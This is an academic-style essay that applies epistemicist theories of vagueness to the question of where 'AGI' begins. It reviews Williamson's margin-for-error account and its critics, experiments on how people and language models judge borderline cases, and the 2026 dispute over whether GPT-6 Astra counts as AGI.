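The definition must specify what stays the same from case to case. Suppose that a company's June release is S66, but its training could easily have gone worse and produced S61. *Epistemicism and modality* (Yli-Vakkuri 2016) discusses two readings of "definitely" that the philosopher Michael Caie distinguishes. On the first, we consider each similar case as a whole, including those where the training went badly. "The June release is AGI" is false in those cases, so it isn't definitely true, but this has nothing to do with vagueness. On the second, we apply each nearby meaning of "AGI" to the June release as it actually is, and the statement is definitely true. The second reading is closer to Williamson's explanation. Caie thinks both have crippling defects. Williamson accepts that his account gives clear guidance only for simple sentences, and he compares extending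 it to adapting a scientific model to messier examples.

"Definitely" is itself vague, because it isn't clear which changes in usage could "easily" have happened. According to *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?*, the word could easily have had a slightly stricter meaning that covered a slightly wider range of alternatives. If the wider range ran from S58 to S66, S65 would count as definitely AGI in the actual sense of "definitely" but not in the stricter one. So people who looked for the first system that was definitely AGI, instead of the first AGI, would face the same difficulty.

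This bears on another of Williamson's arguments, that if it is vague which systems are definitely AGI, then it is also vague which are definitely definitely AGI, and so on at every higher level. He assumes that if a cutoff at S65 is an easy alternative to one at S62, then one at S62 is an easy alternative to one at S65. But if the meaning of "definitely" can vary, the range of easy alternatives might extend three steps from S62 and only two from S65. S65 would then be within range of S62, but not the reverse. *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?* concludes that the argument is unpersuasive. Calculating the levels of knowledge above in steps of exactly three was a simplification for the same reason.

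Whether something is definite also depends on the words people use for it. Williamson's example is "furze" and "gorse", two names for the same plant. Even if their meanings match exactly, either could easily have been slightly broader than the other, so it isn't definite that all furze is gorse. The same may be true of "AGI" and its usual Chinese translation. If both words happened to have their cutoff at S62, no bilingual speaker could know that the cutoffs matched.

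Statements about the word itself are harder to classify. Magidor, in *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness*, discusses statements about the exact height that "tall" picks out. The corresponding statements for "AGI" are:

1. "AGI" refers to systems at least as capable as S62.
2. If "AGI" refers to systems at least as capable as S62, then a system is AGI if and only if it is at least as capable as S62.
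3. A system is AGI if and only if it is at least as capable as S62.

Statement 3 is borderline because it is true on only one of the seven meanings. Statement 2 is definite because anyone can know it just by understanding it. Williamson thinks statement 1 is borderline because "refers" could also have had a slightly different meaning. Magidor argues that it is definite. If people had used "AGI" differently, statement 1 might have been false, but its meaning would have been the same. Only the facts would have been different, as they would have been for "I am rich" if the speaker had lost at roulette.

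If Magidor is right, epistemicists have to give up the almost universally accepted principle that when "P" and "if P then Q" are both definite, "Q" is definite too. The cutoff would still be unknown, since she agrees that nobody knows statement 1. But people's ignorance of what "AGI" refers to would not itself be due to vagueness, and would need a partly different explanation from their ignorance about S62.

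### Whether a possible change of meaning prevents knowledge

In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns (2008) accept for most of the paper that vague words have exact cutoffs, and dispute only Williamson's explanation of why nobody knows them. His explanation relies on a principle they call meta-linguistic belief safety. Roughly, someone knows what she expresses with a sentence only if she couldn't easily have used the same sentence to express a false belief. They argue that knowledge doesn't require this, and give a series of cases where people know something although their beliefs violate the principle.

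Suppose a laboratory has two machines, Atlas and Boreas. This morning the director almost swapped their official names without telling the staff. An engineer then watches Atlas fail a test and thinks, "Atlas failed." If the director had swapped the names, the same words would have been about the other machine, which passed, and her belief would have been false. Yet she seems to know that Atlas failed, since she watched it fail.

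A defender of Williamson could deny that the engineer knows this, or insist that her word "Atlas" would still have meant the machine in front of her. Both replies are somewhat awkward. But the engineer can see which machine failed, whatever anyone calls it, whereas in borderline cases of AGI nobody has an independent way of seeing that S62 belongs with S63 and not with S61. The case therefore suggests that the instability of the word is only part of the reason why nobody can know the cutoff.

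Magidor and Kearns also argue that even if knowledge did require the principle, it wouldn't be enough to show that people can't know the cutoff. If a person's verdicts changed whenever the meaning of "AGI" changed, she would never believe anything false, and her beliefs would be safe. Williamson therefore also needs to claim that nobody's verdicts follow the meaning so closely. Dorr raises a similar question about whether the yellowish-green colour chartreuse is yellow, asking if it is really plausible that every way people have of reaching a true belief about it would lead them to a false one in some similar case. This seems plausible for ordinary speakers, since they go by their general sense of the word. It leaves open whether a survey of everyone's usage or an all-knowing speaker could do better.

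Yli-Vakkuri has an example that is awkward for another reason. Let U be a complete and precise description of how people actually use "AGI", and consider the sentence:

If people use "AGI" in way U, then S62 is AGI.

In textbook logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. On that reading, "If people use 'AGI' in way U, the cutoff is S62" would still have been true if people had used the word differently, because its first part would have been false. If they do use it in way U, the cutoff is S62 and the sentence is again true. So it couldn't easily have been false, and a belief in it looks perfectly safe. But anyone who knew it, and also knew that people use the word in way U, could work out that S62 is AGI.

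Williamson answers that safety also depends on how a person comes to believe something. If people had used "AGI" slightly differently, in way V, the same person would presumably have believed that if people use "AGI" in way V, then S62 is AGI. If V makes S63 the first AGI, that belief would have been false. She would have reached it in much the same way as her actual belief about U, so her actual belief isn't knowledge, just as a man who guesses a true equation doesn't know it. Williamson allows that strange creatures who could believe only the sentence about U, and no similar one, might know it. S62 would then presumably not be a borderline case for them.

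The reply is reasonable, but much now depends on which ways of forming a belief count as similar. In *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, Mahtani (2008) raises a related objection to margin-for-error principles in general, arguing that they fail when the quantity is the same in all similar cases. To adapt the tree example, suppose the tree is plastic and comes from a factory whose only mould gives every tree exactly 3,000 leaves. The woman's glance is no more accurate than before. But "It has at least 3,000 leaves" is now true in every similar case, so the principle doesn't explain why she fails to know it. Mahtani considers and rejects two replies to her objection.

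The cutoff for "AGI" might be fixed in the same way. Perhaps small differences among millions of speakers cancel out, so that the cutoff would have been S62 even if many of them had spoken a little differently. People presumably still couldn't tell whether S62 was AGI, but semantic plasticity wouldn't be the reason. Williamson could say that anyone who guessed S62 might easily have guessed S63 instead. That seems true, but it would be true even if the meaning of "AGI" could never have changed, so plasticity seems unnecessary to the explanation.

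Plasticity is a more believable explanation of why speakers could not know the cutoff for "AGI", a young word with competing definitions, than for "heap", a more stable word.

### What the margin leaves unexplained

Wright's first complaint about Williamson's explanation is that it explains too little. A margin for error may explain why nobody can know that S61 is not AGI and S62 is. But S63 and S64 are both AGI, so the cutoff doesn't fall between them, and nobody can know this either. Wright thinks the reasoning about margins doesn't extend to truths about where the cutoff is not.

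The explanation does seem to extend to every position in the range of seven meanings, from S59 to S65, whether or not the cutoff is really there. To know that S63 and S64 are both AGI, for example, speakers would have to know that S64 is AGI, and on the strictest meaning it isn't. Wright discusses a margin that reaches only the neighbouring item in the series, and a margin of several steps makes more of the series unknowable.

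Beyond that range, Wright's complaint is harder to answer. Suppose that competent speakers who know all the test results hesitate over every system from S55 to S70, but small changes in usage could have put the cutoff only between S59 and S65. Then nothing in the explanation prevents them from knowing that S69 is AGI, yet they hesitate over it. An epistemicist can say that speakers hesitate over S65 to S67 because they don't know that they know. But they can know that they know about S69, so she would have to say that they hesitate because they lack a third level of knowledge, and people don't usually hesitate for that reason. Otherwise she has to widen the range to match the hesitation, and then she needs a reason to think that usage could easily have changed that much.

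Wright also observes that people can't even *justify* a belief about where the cutoff is. A margin for error can't directly explain this, since a justified belief may be false, and so needn't be true in similar cases. Williamson has suggestions for filling this gap, and Wright thinks a simple one would be enough, namely that neighbours in the series don't differ significantly by people's ordinary standards of justification. If S62 differs from S61 by one exam question, nobody could have good reason to call S62 AGI and S61 not AGI. This is plausible, but someone who doesn't believe in cutoffs can give the same explanation.

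Wright's main complaint is that a margin for error belongs to a particular method. He imagines a row of garden canes, each 1/16 of an inch longer than the last. Nobody can pick out the first cane that is at least six feet long by eye, but anyone can with a tape measure. So the margin explains why people can't find the cutoff by their usual means, but not why they can't find it at all. Wright says Williamson ought to either explain why finding it is absolutely impossible or say how someone might find it.

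Part of the answer is that a tape measure removes only doubts about the canes, not doubts about what the word means. Even if evaluators knew the abilities of S62 to any degree of accuracy, all seven meanings of "AGI" would remain possible. Wright anticipates this reply and says the epistemicist then has to explain why people can't know which property the word stands for. Semantic plasticity is meant to explain that as well, but only for people who rely on their ordinary grasp of the word. To that extent, Wright is correct that Williamson hasn't shown the cutoff to be unknowable by every possible method.

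Plasticity also has the strange consequence that the engineer who believes S62 is AGI doesn't know exactly what would make her belief true. Epistemicists can compare this with "water", a word people used for thousands of years without knowing what water was. Wright replies that people who use "water" intend to leave room for discoveries about what it is. Someone who asks a friend to stand "roughly here" has no such intention, and has no idea what it would be to discover where "roughly here" ends. "AGI" is between these two cases. Many people treat the nature of general intelligence as something for science to discover, but few of them expect science to discover whether the line comes at S62 or S63.

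Even a complete explanation of why people couldn't know the cutoff wouldn't be evidence that there is one. Williamson's account gives some reason to expect that people couldn't find a cutoff if it existed, but they also couldn't find one if it didn't exist. Machina and Deutsch (2002) make a related point about physics in *Vagueness, Ignorance, and Margins for Error*. Physics sets limits to exactness that nobody can remove, and physicists needn't conclude that there is a hidden exact value beyond such a limit. They usually don't. Machina and Deutsch also argue that some kinds of vagueness don't fit the model of inexact knowledge at all.

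### Truths that nothing makes true

Sorensen accepts hidden cutoffs but rejects this explanation of them. He thinks a borderline statement is true or false without anything making it so. The cat's position makes "The cat is on the mat" true. But if S63 is AGI, on Sorensen's view nothing about S63, and nothing about how people use "AGI", makes "S63 is AGI" true. Philosophers call this a truth-maker gap. People normally find out whether a statement is true by examining whatever would make it true, or the effects of whatever would, so in this case they would have nothing to examine.

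This explanation applies to every borderline case, no matter how far usage could easily have shifted, so it avoids the objections about the width of the margin. It would also explain absolute borderline cases, which Sorensen describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as cases that no possible inquiry could settle.

But it has problems that Williamson's explanation avoids. If nothing about usage makes S62 the first AGI, the cutoff could apparently have been different without any difference in usage, which Williamson denies. People also seem to know some truths that have no obvious truth-maker, such as that there are no unicorns, so a truth-maker gap may not be enough to prevent knowledge. An opponent of hidden cutoffs will add that a statement is not true if nothing makes it true.

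Williamson (2007), in *Knowledge within the margin for error*, replies that Sorensen criticises the wrong margin-for-error principles, and also objects to Sorensen's appeal to truth-maker gaps. The choice of principle clearly matters, because a principle that varies only the machine can't explain anyone's ignorance about S62, but one that also varies the meaning of "AGI" can. Sorensen's proposal is more attractive if usage is too limited to determine a cutoff.

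## Whether anyone could discover the cutoff

Williamson's explanation applies to people who rely on their ordinary grasp of "AGI". Someone with more data, better instruments or a better mind might still find the cutoff.

### Three senses of "unknowable"

The claim that nobody can know the cutoff could mean any of three things:

- Ordinary speakers can't know it just by using the word as they normally do.
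- People can't know it even with the best technology they could ever build.
- No possible mind could know it.

Sorensen accepts the last and strongest claim, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he calls borderline cases "inquiry resistant".

In a 1994 passage that Kerr and Scharp quote, Williamson asks whether a being with cognitive powers greater than any we can imagine could know that a borderline thin person is thin. He thinks an epistemicist has no special reason to assert or deny this, because what creatures outside the speech community could know is irrelevant, and a case that is borderline for people might not be borderline for them.

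An advanced AI system may not be such a being. S100 is only as good as the best people in each field, so it has no obvious advantage over the best linguists and philosophers, though a still more capable system might. AI systems may also belong to the speech community, since people already talk to them about AGI. If their usage counts, they help set the cutoff they would be looking for.

Kerr and Scharp take Williamson to mean that finding the cutoff is technologically impossible, as human travel to another solar system is. Things that are impossible in this sense can become possible, as using Microsoft Word did between Leibniz's time and Bill Gates's. This reading is more definite than the passage, in which Williamson says only that humans have "no idea how to find out" the answer, and people sometimes find out things they once had no idea how to investigate. Williamson's arguments support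 the claim about ordinary speakers well, but it is harder to say whether they support the claim about technology.

### The omniscient speaker

Someone who knew everything about usage would also cause trouble for Williamson's explanation. Domosławski (2024), in *The omniscient speaker puzzle*, discusses an example from the philosopher Adam Sennet. In one community, the cutoff for "rich" is $40,000. One member, Barney, detects every use of "rich" and knows how usage fixes its meaning. He wants to keep the cutoff there, so whenever someone says something that would move it, he makes sure someone says something that moves it back. Nobody else knows about this. Another member, Jessica, happens to believe the cutoff is $40,000.

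Sennet makes three claims about this community:

- "Rich" isn't semantically plastic, because its cutoff couldn't easily have been different.
- "Rich" is vague, because everyone except Barney hesitates over borderline cases as usual.
- Jessica doesn't know where the cutoff is, although she is right about it.

Williamson uses semantic plasticity to explain our ignorance in borderline cases. If Sennet is right, plasticity can't explain Jessica's ignorance. Her ignorance seems just like everyone else's, so plasticity may not explain theirs either.

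An epistemicist could reply that "rich" is plastic after all. Barney might have abandoned his scheme or chosen another figure, and perhaps those possibilities are close enough to make Jessica's belief unsafe. Williamson concedes that nobody can say how close a possibility must be without relying on prior judgements about knowledge. The reply is therefore impossible to refute but also hard to support, and Domosławski considers it weak.

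A better reply is that Jessica's method is unreliable. Domosławski points out that someone who correctly guesses the number of leaves on a tree could easily have been wrong in two ways. The tree could have had one more leaf while her guess stayed the same, or she could have guessed one more while the tree stayed the same. Barney prevents only the first kind of error, where the facts change. Jessica could still easily have guessed $40,001, so her belief isn't safe. On this view, people are ultimately ignorant of the cutoff because they can't tell slightly different meanings apart, and plasticity is only one way this leads to error.

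This makes "definitely" harder to define. The definition must now cover both what "Jessica's neighbour is rich" could easily have meant and what other beliefs the same method could easily have produced. Domosławski thinks epistemicists can accept this. The reply also depends on what counts as Jessica's method. Suppose her grandfather picked $40,000 at random as the cutoff and drilled it into her as a child, so that she could no longer easily believe anything else. She still doesn't seem to know the cutoff. To explain this, an epistemicist has to count her grandfather's random choice as part of her method, which seems reasonable.

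Another reply changes the theory of knowledge so that a person knows something only if her belief is true in all the relevant *normal* cases. Domosławski compares "rich" to a porcelain vase that a deity protects from every blow. The vase is still fragile, because it would break in normal circumstances. Similarly, the cutoff for "rich" is still disposed to move, although Barney always stops it. Sennet answers that the example doesn't need Barney, since other speakers' remarks might happen to cancel out every shift. Domosławski responds that communities where this doesn't happen are at least as normal. But he isn't convinced by the normality approach, and some versions of it imply the KK principle, which Williamson rejects.

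An epistemicist could also deny that "rich" is vague in Barney's community. On this view, people think it is vague because most words that seem vague are. W. D. Hart argued that even "heap", used of sand, has a precise boundary that people can discover. He held that the smallest stable heap has four grains, three at the bottom and one on top. If Hart is right, philosophers' main example of a vague word has for centuries been a precise one. If "rich" is also precise, Jessica's ignorance is like that of someone who hears that one of two red balls is called "Phil" but doesn't know which.

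Domosławski recommends this reply to epistemicists who want plasticity to be the whole explanation. But it implies that "rich" could become vague on the day Barney retires, without any ordinary speaker noticing. It also conflicts with the standard definition of vagueness, because Jessica's neighbours can know exactly how much money a man has and still be unable to say whether he is rich. The reply about unreliable methods avoids both problems, so it seems the best of the four.

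### A body that polices "AGI"

No real person could do what Barney does, but an institution might try. Suppose S62 is the first AGI and a standards institute wants to keep it that way. The institute monitors articles, contracts and conversations, and whenever people begin to use "AGI" more strictly, it pays someone to use the word more loosely. If the institute knew as much as Barney, what other people could know would depend on what it told them.

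| What the institute announces | What other people can know |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Neither where the cutoff is nor that anyone is keeping it fixed |
| That it keeps the cutoff fixed, but not where | That the cutoff is fixed, but not where it is |
| That it keeps the cutoff at S62 | That S62 is the first AGI |

Domosławski says the same about Barney. If Barney announced his figure, Jessica could know the cutoff, because asking the person who controls a word's meaning is a safe way to learn what the word means. If he announced only that he had a figure, people would presumably stop treating "rich" as vague and start treating it as a word with a secret boundary.

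A real institute wouldn't know at the start where the cutoff was. It could survey people every month and use publicity to keep the share who call S62 AGI at 50 percent. But Williamson denies that the cutoff depends only on such percentages, so the cutoff could move while the survey results stayed the same.

The institute could also announce a cutoff at S62 without knowing whether it was correct. If everyone adopted it, "AGI" would then have a known cutoff at S62, but as with any stipulated cutoff, nobody would have learned where the old one was.

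### Finding the cutoff from data

Kerr and Scharp argue that machine learning could give people much of what Barney knows. They start from surveillance capitalism, the business of collecting vast amounts of data about people's behaviour, including much of what they say, and selling it to advertisers. They divide Williamson's case for unknowable cutoffs into four claims and reply to each.

| Williamson's claim | Kerr and Scharp's reply |
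| --- | --- |
| Nobody knows the whole pattern of usage. | Companies now record enough of it to support generalisations about the rest. |
| Usage could easily have been slightly different, which would have changed the meaning. | Meaning depends on a few central patterns, and only large changes would affect them. |
| Nobody knows how usage fixes meaning. | Linguists already know which usage matters and have theories that derive meanings from it. |
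| Usage includes mistakes, and nobody can separate them from correct uses. | Mistakes about particular cases don't affect the central patterns. |

Everything except the reply about data relies on Kerr and Scharp's view that linguists test theories of meaning mostly against speakers' judgements about which sentences are synonymous, which contradict each other and which follow from which. For example, people agree that someone who buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight buttered the bread in the kitchen. Someone who mistakes a few windows for doors will still accept the usual inferences about windows, so the mistakes don't change what "window" means.

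Such judgements reveal very little about where the cutoff is. Speakers agree that every AGI is an AI system, and that if S62 is AGI and S63 is better at everything, S63 is AGI too. These judgements fit a cutoff at S62, S63 or S40 equally well. Kerr and Scharp consider the objection that knowledge of this kind isn't knowledge of exact boundaries. They reply that linguists' theories assign exact extensions to words, and that Williamson's defenders must show why this isn't enough. But a linguist can give "AGI" an exact extension to simplify the mathematics, without any evidence that the extension begins at S62 rather than S63.

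Kerr and Scharp also count patterns of classification as relevant, and these could matter more to the cutoff. But if the way people classify S60 helps to fix the cutoff, small changes in usage might move it, and people's mistakes matter again. If only large changes in classification can affect meaning, the cutoff is more stable, but it is hard to see how such broad patterns could fix the cutoff at one system rather than the next.

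The reply about data is stronger. Suppose an AI system had a complete record of usage and knew how usage fixes meaning. If people had used "AGI" slightly more strictly, the system's record would have been different and it would have calculated a different cutoff. Its answer couldn't easily have been wrong, so semantic plasticity would not prevent it from knowing the cutoff. The remaining obstacle is Williamson's claim that nobody knows how usage fixes meaning.

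A machine-learning system might try to learn how a word's usage determines its cutoff by comparing the usage of many words with their cutoffs. But most words with known cutoffs, such as "adult" in a legal code, get them from explicit definitions. Nobody can supply vague words with known cutoffs, so the system would lack the examples it most needed. It could look for the simplest theory that fits all the clear cases, but trusting that theory would require a reason to think that meaning depends on use in a simple way, and Williamson suspects that it doesn't.

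### The "Ultimate Dictionary"

To show that cutoffs are discoverable, Kerr and Scharp imagine an app called the "Ultimate Dictionary". You point your phone at a wall and ask whether it is mauve, and the app answers that it is lavender. They suggest programmers could build it from language-processing algorithms, classifiers, or "artificial theorists". Artificial theorists would construct theories of meaning, much as one existing algorithm worked out equations of motion from data about moving objects.

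In 2022, Kerr and Scharp thought such an app was likely in the near future. Today anyone can show a chatbot a photograph of a wall and ask whether the wall is mauve. But an app that always gives an answer might still not reliably identify where mauve ends.

In Kerr and Scharp's more realistic example, experts know a plant's genetics and biochemistry but don't know whether to call it an orchid. A classifier trained on experts' earlier decisions then predicts that it is an orchid. Kerr and Scharp stipulate that the plant is an orchid and that this depends partly on usage nobody had surveyed. They conclude that people now know it is an orchid, and that "orchid" has become less vague. They contrast this with ordinary science, where experts know how people use "orchid" and a genetic test supplies a missing fact about the plant.

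Kerr and Scharp say such progress could be described as bringing vagueness to an end, if vagueness is by definition ignorance that people can't overcome. They prefer to define vagueness as ignorance that people can reduce, a view they call *technological epistemicism*. It keeps Williamson's exact cutoffs but drops the claim that they are permanently unknowable. They don't say that this view is true. They think some borderline cases are probably due to ignorance, others to gaps in what people's usage determines, and others to indeterminacy in the world itself. If S60 falls into one of those gaps, there is nothing about it for the app to discover.

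They also claim that making even one word slightly less vague would refute epistemicism, which seems too strong. If better data showed that S59 was not AGI, Williamson could say that S59 had only seemed to be a borderline case, and that it was still impossible to know whether S60 to S64 were AGI.

### Whether predicted verdicts reveal a cutoff

Assuming the plant is an orchid avoids the hardest question, which is whether the classifier has found a boundary or created one. Égré explains that a classifier typically gives each new item a probability of belonging to a category, and that someone has to choose how high that probability must be for the item to count as a member. The choice depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

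Suppose a classifier trained on people's verdicts gives S60 a 50 percent probability of being AGI, and the odds double with every two further systems. S62 then gets 67 percent and S64 gets 80 percent, while S56 gets 20 percent. If wrongly calling a system AGI is four times as bad as wrongly withholding the word, the classifier should apply it only at 80 percent or above. At exactly 80 percent, the two choices are equally risky, because a 20 percent chance of the worse mistake is as bad as an 80 percent chance of the other.

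| Which mistake is worse | Probability required | First system the classifier calls AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing an AGI is four times as bad | 20 percent | S56 |
| Both are equally bad | 50 percent | S60 |
| A false announcement is four times as bad | 80 percent | S64 |

Every row uses the same data and probabilities. A regulator worried about missing a dangerous system and an investor worried about hype could therefore use the same classifier and get cutoffs eight systems apart, without either discovering where AGI begins.

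A model could accurately predict how people use a word even if the word had no exact cutoff. Égré describes a model in which the threshold for "tall" varies from one judgement to the next, with an average of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance that someone is judged tall rises smoothly with height, reaching about 84 percent at 185 cm. Even if this model predicted everyone's verdicts perfectly, it wouldn't follow that being tall begins at 180 cm.

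Even if a classifier found the cutoff, it is hard to see how anyone could check. Programmers usually test a classifier on cases whose answers they know. Suppose everyone knows that S54 is not AGI and that S71 is. The first AGI could then be any of the 17 systems from S55 to S71, and 17 classifiers that each chose a different one would all classify the known cases correctly. To choose between the classifiers, people would need to know which systems in between are AGI, or have an independent theory of how usage fixes meaning.

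Kerr and Scharp think people will trust the app only if it explains its answers. They imagine an "Explain Answer" button that runs SHAP, an existing method for estimating how much each input influenced a classifier's prediction. If the classifier had identified a plant, SHAP might pick out the narrowness of its leaves and the colour of its flowers. If it had classified S62 as AGI, SHAP might pick out S62's score for learning on the job. That would explain why the classifier gave its answer, but not why S62 had learned well enough to count as AGI and S61 hadn't.

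Kerr and Scharp mention that someone who disagrees with the app could say the wall *should* count as mauve and go on calling it that. But if nearly everyone deferred to the app, its answers would become correct, for the same reason that the standards institute's would. The app would then have changed what "mauve" means, so its success wouldn't show that it had found the old boundary.

### How people judge borderline cases

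Any such app would have to learn from what people say about borderline cases. Psychologists and philosophers have studied these judgments, partly to find out whether people treat a borderline case like a fact they don't know. Bonini, Osherson and colleagues concluded that people do in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* (1999). Williamson was one of the four authors.

Researchers gave questionnaires to 652 students at Italian universities. Some students wrote down the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and others the greatest height that makes it false. In one of the studies, the averages were 179.6 cm and 164.1 cm, a gap of about 15 cm. For "old", the averages were 76.6 and 62.3 years.

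A further study used boundaries that are exact but unknown to most people. Some students gave the smallest height that would make a man at least average among 30-year-old Italians, and others gave the greatest height that would make him shorter than average. Their answers averaged 171.5 cm and 150.5 cm respectively, so there was a gap again. Bonini and colleagues inferred that people think of "tall" as having an exact boundary whose location they don't know. They thought people would rather withhold a word wrongly than apply it wrongly, so each group gave heights well on its own side of the boundary.

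Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, found a flaw in the questions. The instructions asked for the *smallest* height at which it is true to say that a man is tall, but the line students filled in said that this is true "if his height is greater than or equal to" some number. Someone who thinks that tallness starts at 170 cm can truthfully write 180 or even 500. Students' caution alone could therefore have produced the gap.

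They tested this with 713 Canadian undergraduates. Some answered English versions of the original questions, and others answered reworded questions that asked only for the smallest or greatest value. These were the averages for the vague words:

| Word | Original wording: smallest true | Original wording: greatest false | Reworded: smallest true | Reworded: greatest false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
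| "tall" | 182.5 cm | 177.3 cm | 166.9 cm | 173.5 cm |
| "old" | 58.6 years | 52.3 years | 38.7 years | 43.7 years |
| "long" (of a film) | 144.5 minutes | 124.1 minutes | 99.4 minutes | 106.6 minutes |

With the original wording, the gaps appeared again. With the new wording they vanished, and for "tall" there was a statistically significant overlap instead. The results from the new wording aren't very reliable either. The greatest heights students gave for "not tall" had a standard deviation of 68 cm, which suggests some of them misunderstood the question or didn't take it seriously.

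Serchuk and colleagues don't think any version of the experiment could decide between theories of vagueness, since each theory could explain a gap, an overlap or neither. They also point out that asking for "the smallest height" presupposes that there is one. A consistent epistemicist would have to leave the answer blank, because she thinks she can't know it. Some students did leave blanks, and others complained in writing that the question was absurd. The comparison with "average height" is also doubtful, because people use that phrase loosely. Someone who knows the exact average may still describe a man who is a centimetre or two shorter as average height.

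In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, whose heights ranged from 5 ft 4 in to 6 ft 6 in. The students marked statements about each man "true", "false" or "can't tell", which let them say that they didn't know. The man of 5 ft 11 in was the borderline case.

| Statement about the man of 5 ft 11 in | True | False | Can't tell |
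| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

If the students had thought of his tallness as a fact they didn't know, many more should have chosen "can't tell". An epistemicist could reply that people don't like to admit ignorance and mark "false" to be safe. But that doesn't explain why nearly 45 percent said he was both tall and not tall, which is a contradiction in classical logic.

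Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that "tall" has a strict reading and a loose one. On the strict reading, a man is tall only if he counts as tall wherever we might reasonably draw the line. On the loose reading, he need only count as tall on one such line. People usually choose the strict reading because it is more informative. But "tall and not tall" could never be true on that reading, so people read it loosely, to mean that the man is a borderline case. In a later experiment, described in a talk abstract from Stockholm University, Égré and Jérémy Zehr found that people accept "both" and "neither" descriptions but clearly prefer "neither".

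These results count against the idea that people think of borderline cases as unknown facts. They bear much less on whether cutoffs exist, because Williamson can say that people are ignorant without realising it. Results supporting Bonini and colleagues wouldn't have shown that cutoffs exist either, since people could believe in a boundary that isn't there. A more direct test of how people think about borderline cases would be to ask the same people whether S60 is AGI and whether it has an even number of parameters, and compare how often they choose "can't tell" for each question.

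### Language models and vague words

*Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) applies a similar contrast to language models. It has separate categories for unknown facts, such as whether the number of stars in the universe is even, and vague statements, such as "a man of 1.75 metres is tall". Models score each statement separately for truth, falsity and indeterminacy. The paper predicts that unknown facts will score low for truth and very high for indeterminacy, while vague statements will score high for truth and only moderately for indeterminacy. This pattern would suggest that models don't treat vagueness as ordinary ignorance, but they might just be copying how people write about the two subjects.

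Someone who wanted to build the "Ultimate Dictionary" from a language model would first need the model to match people's verdicts, which models do only partly. *VAQUUM* (2025) collected human judgements of statements that describe pictures using words like "few" and "many", and compared them with the judgements of models that process both images and text. The models followed the human pattern to some extent, but how closely depended on the testing method.

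*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports larger differences. Every model tested differed significantly from people when choosing words like "a few" and "most" to describe proportions. Models that reason before answering organised the words in a more human way than the others did. They came closest to people on "most", while the other models came closest on "a few".

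In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a researcher at Georgia Tech had one model, Claude Haiku, turn ten vague words of degree into numerical amounts. The model gave similar amounts for words of different strength. The researcher plans to give people the same task, because if they do the same, the cause may be the English words and not the model.

None of these studies is about "AGI", but they suggest a practical problem with using a language model to find the term's cutoff. If a model's answers depend on how people test it, the same model could put the first AGI at S58 when asked for a yes or no, and at S66 when asked for a score out of ten.

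## Whether disputes over arrival are factual and can be settled

If nobody can find the cutoff for "AGI", two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may be arguing about a fact that neither could ever establish. They may also be arguing about things they could find out or agree on, and real disputes usually involve both.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether he was making a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

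In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that hadn't happened. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." TechSpot (2026) noted that this was his second such declaration of the year. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and had many more chips to sell. This financial interest is a reason to want better evidence than Huang's word, though it doesn't make him wrong.

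Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would be amazed if Astra matched every human cognitive ability, and he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney didn't believe Astra was AGI either, because she thought the term had no definition stable enough to judge it by.

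The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compares Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and a list of ten tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6 percent on a test of computer use. But nobody had tested it directly on some of the other proposed abilities, and the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game. The paper concludes that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

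After Astra's launch, people still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. In October, the annual State of AI Report predicted "AGI 2027", which implies that it had not. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction comes without a definition, so it is unclear how anyone will grade it. One forecasting panel did define AGI, as AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth of their field at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost, and gave a median date of 2050. The panel answered before Astra came out, but its definition is so demanding that a single release might not have changed many answers. In December 2026, informed people still put the arrival of AGI anywhere from several years ago to decades from now.

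### Disagreements about ability

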